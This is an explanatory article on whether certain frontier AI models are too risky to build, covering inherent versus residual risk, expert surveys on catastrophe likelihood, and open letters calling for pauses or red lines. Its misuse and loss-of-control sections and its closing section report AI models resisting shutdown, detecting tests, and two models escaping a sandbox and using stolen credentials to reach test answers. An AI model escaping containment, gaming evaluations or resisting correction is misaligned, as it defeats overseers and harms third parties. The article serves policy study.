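# Whether some frontier AI models are too risky to develop, and what expert agreement on AI risk can show

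## What does it mean to call an AI model too risky to develop?

Some researchers, companies and governments hold that nobody should build certain frontier AI models, because no available safeguard would reduce their risk to an acceptable level. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. These models run both chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, or guarding the servers that store it.

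Calling an AI model too risky to develop goes further than the familiar demand that companies release AI carefully. It concerns making the model, and a company does a great deal with a model before anyone outside can use it.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes how companies build these models in stages. They first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, images and other material. Pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from this material, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use the model and remove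 its safeguards.

Post-training refines this raw model. Developers train it on good examples, reward it for correct or useful answers, and test it between rounds of training until it behaves as they want. They then connect it to other software, such as a web browser or a filter that blocks harmful requests. The company puts the system to use only after these steps, either among its own staff or outside the company, where it can offer a paid service or publish the weights for anyone to download.

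Development covers everything before outsiders get access: training, testing and use inside the company. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about those decisions than about public releases.

A rule against development could apply at several points. The company could decline to start training. It could stop partway, since developers commonly save "checkpoint" copies during training and can test those. Or it could finish the model, get alarming test results, and then end all use of the model and lock up or delete the weights.

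Developers have worse evidence about a model's risks the earlier they decide whether to build it. Before training, they have no model to test and can only forecast from smaller versions. After training, the evidence is much better, but someone could steal the model's weights. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warn that theft is feasible before any release, and they cite Meta's LLaMA model as an example of how quickly leaked weights can spread. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to make a new go/no-go decision before each major stage or investment, so that they don't rely entirely on one early guess.

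### Risk before and after safeguards

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI guidance, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and how bad its consequences would be. For AI models, it helps to measure both inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for safeguards, and residual risk, which is what remains once the available safeguards are in place. The term "inherent risk" comes from corporate risk management. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* defines it there as the risk that exists when management has taken no direct action to change it.

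An invented example shows how the two relate. Suppose that a model with no safeguards would have a 1 in 100 chance per year of enabling a mass-casualty attack, and that its safeguards would prevent 99% of such attacks. Then

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 per year. If the most that society will accept is 1 in 1,000, the company may build the model. If the limit is 1 in a million, the safeguards would have to prevent 99.99% of attacks, and if nobody has safeguards that good, the model is too risky to develop. Real cases are messier. Attackers adapt, nobody knows either input well, and the sum leaves out whatever good the model would do.

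So a high inherent risk does not by itself make a model too risky to develop, and the same model can be above or below the limit depending on who holds it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 people from companies, governments and universities contributed, concludes that published weights currently lack effective safeguards against misuse. The residual risk of a model with published weights is therefore close to its inherent risk. The assessment also depends on what people could already do without the model. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above that baseline, so a model that repeats what any library holds adds little risk.

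No one can sensibly demand that safeguards remove all risk from an AI model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a system is safe, starts from the practice of other safety-critical industries, where some risk always remains and a named "risk owner" must either accept it or spend more to reduce it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a repeated procedure in which the developer assesses the risk, compares it with a limit chosen beforehand, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and assesses it again. If the risk is still too high and the developer has no more safeguards to add, the remaining option is not to develop the model. Risk managers regard this as an ordinary option. The international vocabulary reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment* includes avoiding a risk by "deciding not to start or continue with the activity".

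### Wait, redesign, or never

People who call a model too risky to develop can mean three quite different things, and they often do not say which.

People who call a model too risky to develop may mean that no safeguard available today is enough, so the developer should wait. That claim would stop being true once safeguards improved enough. There is evidence that current safeguards against misuse fall short. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

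People who call a model too risky to develop may mean that no known method can make this kind of design safe. Waiting for better filters would then be pointless, though a different design might serve the same purpose with acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety engineers already rank their measures in a similar way, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and warnings to the user last. The claim that no known method would work needs much more support than the call to wait, because it has to rule out even methods that no company has yet used.

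Or they may mean that this kind of model should never exist, whatever the safeguards. This view is easiest to defend for a narrow tool with a harmful purpose. Anderljung and colleagues mention models that optimise the virulence of pathogens, and think existing law should already cover anyone who builds a dangerous narrow model on purpose. The view is much harder to defend for a general-purpose model, because the knowledge that helps an attacker design a pathogen may also help a doctor design a vaccine. The question depends partly on what people value, so better data on safeguards could not settle it.

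An expert can consistently accept the first of these claims and reject the other two, because believing that today's safeguards are poor doesn't commit them to believing that good ones are impossible. Most published rules ask developers only to wait until they have sufficient mitigations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes typical wording from a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which called on them to state when further development "will not proceed due to insufficient mitigations".

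### The official wordings

The idea entered AI policy through a handful of texts from 2023 and 2024. NIST's guidance gives the plainest instruction, which is that the makers of an AI system that presents unacceptable risk should safely stop both developing and deploying it "until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST's three examples are when significant harm is imminent, when severe harm is already occurring, and when "catastrophic risks are present". The word "until" makes this a conditional pause. NIST sets no threshold for when the pause should begin, and leaves the level of tolerable risk to laws, industry norms and the organisation itself. It is now revising the framework.

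Anderljung and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that a model's assessed risk should determine how its developer may deploy it, and they sketched four levels of risk. Their paper has 24 authors, some of whom then worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions |
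| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person, without new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for instance for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
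| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pathogen able to cause a COVID-scale pandemic, and order its manufacture by itself | Do not release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Even the bottom row concerns a model that already exists. Anderljung and colleagues treat the decision to train separately, and more tentatively. They suggest that developers predict a model's capabilities from smaller versions and take steps to avoid training dangerous models. They also raise the possibility of requiring a government licence to develop a model as well as to release it. Their reasons are that thieves can steal a model before its release, that internal use and small trials blur the line between development and deployment, and that a company might use some models to great effect without ever releasing them widely. As precedents,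 they point to US rules that require a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft and require most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government. But they would reserve licences for the highest-risk work, and thought that licensing in 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

The strongest official wording came a year later, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made a voluntary pledge, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess risks across a model's life, including, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to publish a safety framework, which explains what dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them, and to set thresholds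 beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, included that sentence in its press release.

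The pledge covers developing a model as well as deploying it, and its explicit test is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Companies still have a lot of discretion because they choose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed them. Ziosi and colleagues found that practice has since diverged. Some developers treat a threshold as a signal to stop, while others treat it as a signal to add stricter protections and continue.

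### Misuse, loss of control and self-improvement

The argument that some models are too risky to build rests mostly on three dangers. One is misuse, above all for biological or cyber attacks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that several developers report their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. It is still unclear how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would stop an attacker. The evidence is more direct in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of intrusions, and newer models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders can also use those discoveries. Misuse requires a malicious person to get access to the model, so the danger depends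 heavily on whether the model is released or stolen and how good its safeguards are.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain control. It can happen without anyone acting maliciously. People might hand over control gradually, or a system might actively undermine the measures meant to contain it. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough for this, but they pointed to experiments in which models resisted shutdown or acted to avoid replacement. Loss of control is hard to test for because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. When the testing group Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning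 whether it actually pursues the goals its developers intend. A system could escape control inside the company that built it, before any release.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human help. A model that is good at AI research helps build one that is better at it, and each round may take less time than the last. Most of the harm people fear from this would come through the other two dangers. Capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them or design safeguards for them, and a safety assessment of one model could be out of date before its successor is finished. This process could run entirely during development, when outsiders see least, and even the developers may not see everything. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and warn that human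 operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

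## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

Since 2022, researchers have asked several groups of experts how likely AI is to cause a global disaster. The groups' typical estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a disaster, what time period they asked about, and whom they asked.

### Large harms within five years

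Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another without meeting. In each round, experts answer anonymously and give reasons. They then see the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and may revise their own. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the rest, and repeated rounds clear up disagreements that come only from misreading a definition. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

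The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons, though each expert rated only the kinds they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or other comparable damage, such as the global collapse of democracy.

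They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short and accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

Under business as usual, experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm came from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%. The estimate for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk closest to loss of control, was about 17%.

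With pragmatic mitigations, every figure fell, but five risks stayed above 10%. The figures were 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for the concentration of power in a few hands. The figure for AI pursuing its own goals fell to 9%. Environmental harm and unemployment depend mostly on how widely people use AI, so refusing to build one especially dangerous model would do little to reduce either.

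Losses of $100 billion are much easier to reach than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one panellist who still thought the question "severely flawed" because it counted losses even if society gained overall. The panellist gave the example of 200 graphic designers who each lose a $50,000 salary for a year. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

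The experts gave one figure for everything, so their answers don't show how much of the 21.5% refers to deaths and how much to money or politics. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press release on the study, one of the researchers described the 18-of-24 result as what experts expect "if no action is taken to reduce risk". Business as usual is milder than that, because it assumes that everybody continues to take their current precautions.

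The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides a rough check on these numbers. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every few weeks or months. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

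In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert, the one in the middle when all the answers stand in order, said 62%. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 1 in 4 chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that gives

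0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or roughly 15% by 2031.

This is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the experts' own products. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 90%, 62% and 20%, and the chance of its arriving by 2031, if it happens, at 5%, 50% and 25% respectively. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 15.5%. But the experts' own products are 4.5%, 31% and 5%, with a median of 5%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure instead. The institute's summary also isn't entirely clear about whether the 1 in 4 is conditional on the event happening. If it isn't, the chance by 2031 is 25%.

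If 15% is about right, it is surprisingly low compared with the Delphi figures. The LEAP event requires only 50 deaths from any AI-related cause, yet its estimate is below the Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities alone. So the Delphi study's loose definition of catastrophe can't fully explain why its figures are higher.

One likely reason is that the institute asked about a single event, while a Delphi expert could add up many small losses over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would total more than $100 billion without any memorable event, though AI would be responsible for only part of it. Political harm probably explains less, since the median LEAP expert expects about as many of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040 as today. That forecast doesn't assume any particular pace of AI progress.

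The LEAP forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Some of these disasters would not need a frontier model, since a mediocre system in charge of a power grid could kill 50 people.

### Deaths on a global scale

In the same wave of LEAP, the institute also asked a question with a far higher threshold: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population (now over 800 million people) within five years. The panel answered separately for two possible futures, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

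The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher with rapid progress mainly because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how bad things would get. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

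The institute also asked about global catastrophes from any cause. For the rapid future, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%. The institute then calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid future and roughly 30% in the slow future.

To turn the two conditional forecasts into one overall forecast, one would need to know how likely each future is. If the rapid future had a 20% chance and the slow one 80%, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. With even odds it would be 6%. (This leaves out the panel's middle scenario.)

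LEAP had asked about these futures in an earlier wave, but the answers are hard to use. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, describes how the institute misreported them. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a tenth of the panel to choose "rapid", so the expected share of votes is not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report and said the mistake did not affect its main findings. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others did too.

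The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, used the same 10% definition but did not ask about the two futures separately. Its 30 AI experts gave a median probability of 12% by 2100, and its 88 superforecasters gave about 2%. The experts' median was slightly higher than the one LEAP's experts gave in 2026, even for rapid progress. These results don't suggest that experts became more alarmed over those four years, though the two groups were made up of different people.

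In autumn 2023, a much larger survey reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one question from this series of surveys, respondents are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI will ...* reproduces the question for a prediction market. The median researcher gave about 5% to the worst outcome. That estimate assumes the technology arrives, has no deadline, and also covers extremely bad outcomes other than extinction.

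The highest typical figure comes from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked them, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

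| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| 30 AI experts in the 2022 tournament | The same | 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 12% by 2100 |
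| 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050, 2.13% by 2100 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | About 5%, no deadline |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% by 2100 |

The highest of the 2030 figures is 1%, about a twentieth of the Delphi study's 21.5%. These figures don't contradict each other, because a disaster could cost $100 billion, or kill two million people, and still fall hundreds of millions of deaths short of the 10% mark.

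### Can the Delphi study's 18 risks be added up?

Anyone who reads that 18 separate risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe may conclude that some catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent, so that one happening made the others no more or less likely, the chance of escaping all 18 would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would then be

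1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%.

Very few people in the other surveys would accept anything like that number. Saeri and colleagues don't accept it either, and warn in a footnote that they never assessed the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Two other categories, competition between developers and the failure of governance, are mostly causes of disasters that also appear elsewhere on the list. If a company rushed out an unsafe model and criminals used it for a devastating cyberattack, the disaster could fall under four of the 24 categories. If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The experts' answers are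 therefore compatible with an overall chance of anywhere from about 22% to 85% or more.

The individual estimates also seem too high. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks. One of these is exposure to toxic content, for which a catastrophe would mean something like civil wars or a global breakdown of trust within five years. Another is harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their charts because respondents found it so hard to rate. Since people gave a 5% answer even to a question they could not interpret, some of the 5% probably comes from the format. Many people will put a few points in the top box of five, labelled "catastrophic", just to be safe.

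A few high estimates can pull the mean well above the median. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9% but the median is 1%. The Delphi figures are means, while most of the others in this section are medians. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with public forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is a factor of ten, or the difference between 10% and 1%.

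The overlap and the inflation are both real, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them. The figures are better evidence of which risks experts consider worst than of how likely any of those risks is.

### Who answered, and how far apart they were

People who spend their time on AI risk are more likely to answer a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues could trace invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other respondents volunteered through a public form open to anyone qualified. Only nine respondents reported working at a frontier AI company. Each expert rated only subjects they were familiar with, so some results also depend on small groups who had chosen to specialise in the risk they were rating. Just 34 people rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

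The selection was stronger still among the 59 safety leaders, who attended a meeting about threats to humanity's survival. People who think such threats are negligible would have little reason to go. The leaders' 25% is good evidence of what leading people in that field believe, but not of what AI experts in general believe. The 2023 survey of published researchers has less of this problem because its sample did not depend on an interest in safety, and its median was 5%.

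Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. But LEAP's superforecasters rated the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, slightly more likely than its experts did. The two groups evidently disagree mainly about whether serious harm would escalate to mass death, and nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes that could settle who is right.

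The medians also don't show how widely people within each group disagreed. Estimates from the safety leaders ran from 5% to 95%. Among the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament who gave a figure above zero for human extinction from AI by 2100, the lowest twentieth said less than one in a million and the highest twentieth said 37% or more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

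The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about that risk. The concerned group, all of them subject experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, which is over 160 times lower, so an average of the two figures would not represent either group's view.

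Expert opinion can also shift a lot between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when AI will match people in every area. The median answer was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Researchers may have learned from rapid progress, or they may have followed an old habit of placing the milestone 15 to 25 years away. Repeated panels such as LEAP can help distinguish these explanations because they record how the same person's forecasts change.

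### What the experts agree on

Experts can agree that AI could cause a catastrophe without agreeing on how likely that is. Even if they agree on the likelihood, they can still disagree about what to do.

Experts broadly agree that a catastrophe is possible. The best evidence outside the surveys is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and drafts also went to companies and civil society groups for comment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats several dangerous developments as established: state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out biological misuse by novices, and safety testing has become less reliable.

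A United Nations panel of independent scientists and experts reached a similar position in its preliminary report. The United Nations (2026) announced on 1 July that the panel had found safeguards unable to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) also reports the panel's warning that nothing guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm. Because this warning is about what could happen, people who put the chance at 0.1% and at 50% could both agree with it.

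Agreement is weaker on loss of control than on misuse. Some Delphi participants thought AI systems have no real goals of their own, or that such a catastrophe is implausible with current designs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, like Bengio and colleagues, says that current systems are not yet capable enough for a full loss of control, but it adds that they are improving in relevant ways. The report also says that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios "vary widely", according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

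Experts do not agree on the probability of catastrophe. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. Delphi studies often aim at consensus, but Saeri and colleagues tested for it only on the questions of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. To count as consensus, at least 90% of the answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with most of them exactly on it. For the probabilities, they published averages. The experts also differed on which risks worried them most. When all 272 could pick their top three concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

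The surveys reveal least about policy. The Delphi experts largely agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, bear the most responsibility for addressing the risks. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask them which measures would work or should be adopted. They mention a moratorium on frontier development as one possible response to a risk that nobody can reduce, but their respondents did not vote on it. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses the line "Experts point to three implications" to introduce a call for stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination, but these are the research team's conclusions. Many of the experts may share them, and many are co-authors of the paper, but the survey did not measure whether they agree.

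LEAP's forecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster could expect such a restriction without supporting it. The organisers of the safety leaders' survey came closer to policy when they asked where people working on existential risk should direct more effort. Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power. The risk categories they could rate did not include a pause in AI development, but one respondent wrote it in and asked for "much more".

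## What have AI experts and developers jointly called for?

Researchers who survey experts about AI risk rarely ask them what should be done about it. People who sign open letters do request something, but they usually don't estimate the probability of any outcome. Since 2023, AI scientists and company employees have signed several such statements. In most, they ask for attention, rules or the ability to slow down. They rarely ask anyone not to build a particular kind of model.

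Lists of signatures don't show who declined to sign. The same people also keep signing, so the statements below are not all independent judgements. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for his work on neural networks, signed six of them.

### The early statements

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a letter calling on all AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. It was the first such letter to reach a wide public, and one of the most demanding. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Elon Musk, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. No leading company paused, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

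In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of the companies that had carried on training signed this one, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another winner of the 2018 Turing Award. The statement is only a request for attention, so someone could sign it while believing that careful companies should build powerful AI as fast as possible, before careless ones do.

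The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a more specific statement. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Russell and the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. Two of these are that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" or to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. The other three concern seeking power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving the system's own developers.

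Taken literally, the words "should be able to" rule out building any model with such an ability. They could also be read more loosely, as allowing a developer to build the model if safeguards keep it from using the ability. The first reading concerns a model's inherent risk and the second its residual risk, and the scientists' short statement doesn't make clear which they meant.

### Red lines and superintelligence

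In September 2025 a much larger group took the idea of red lines to the United Nations General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI", with means of enforcing it, by the end of 2026. It has over 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed. More than 90 organisations also joined, including PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu.ai.

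PauseAI and an AI developer could sign the same text because the campaign endorses no particular red line. Its organisers say that red lines may prohibit developing a system as well as using it, but they leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Many of their examples concern use, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Another example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could still build such an agent under that rule if it kept the agent under control. Governments have not reached the agreement, with less than four weeks of 2026 left.

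A month after the red lines campaign began, the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The statement now has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but most signatories are not AI experts. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, as signatories.

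The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories are therefore asking developers to wait, with no end date. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build, because the ban stays as long as scientists disagree. Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe are so far apart that agreement could take a very long time, depending on how broad the consensus must be and who decides that it exists, which the statement doesn't specify.

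The requirement for public support could block superintelligence even if scientists considered it safe, for example because people expected it to take their jobs. The public would probably withhold its support for now. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The signatories don't all describe their request in the same way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. It also quotes Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The press release also defines superintelligence differently, as beating all humans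 at *most* mental tasks rather than essentially all of them. A developer could meet that definition much sooner, with a system that was still worse than people at many things.

### Calls from inside the companies

People who work at the frontier companies have mostly asked for a way to slow development later. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in a blog post that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Its main reason was the prospect of recursive self-improvement. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company suggested arms-control treaties as a loose model but gave few details.

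The idea gained support after an accident in July. Two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

On 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They reason that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. Society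 may then need to buy time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Nobody yet has the tools to pace the whole frontier together, so the signatories want them developed before they are needed.

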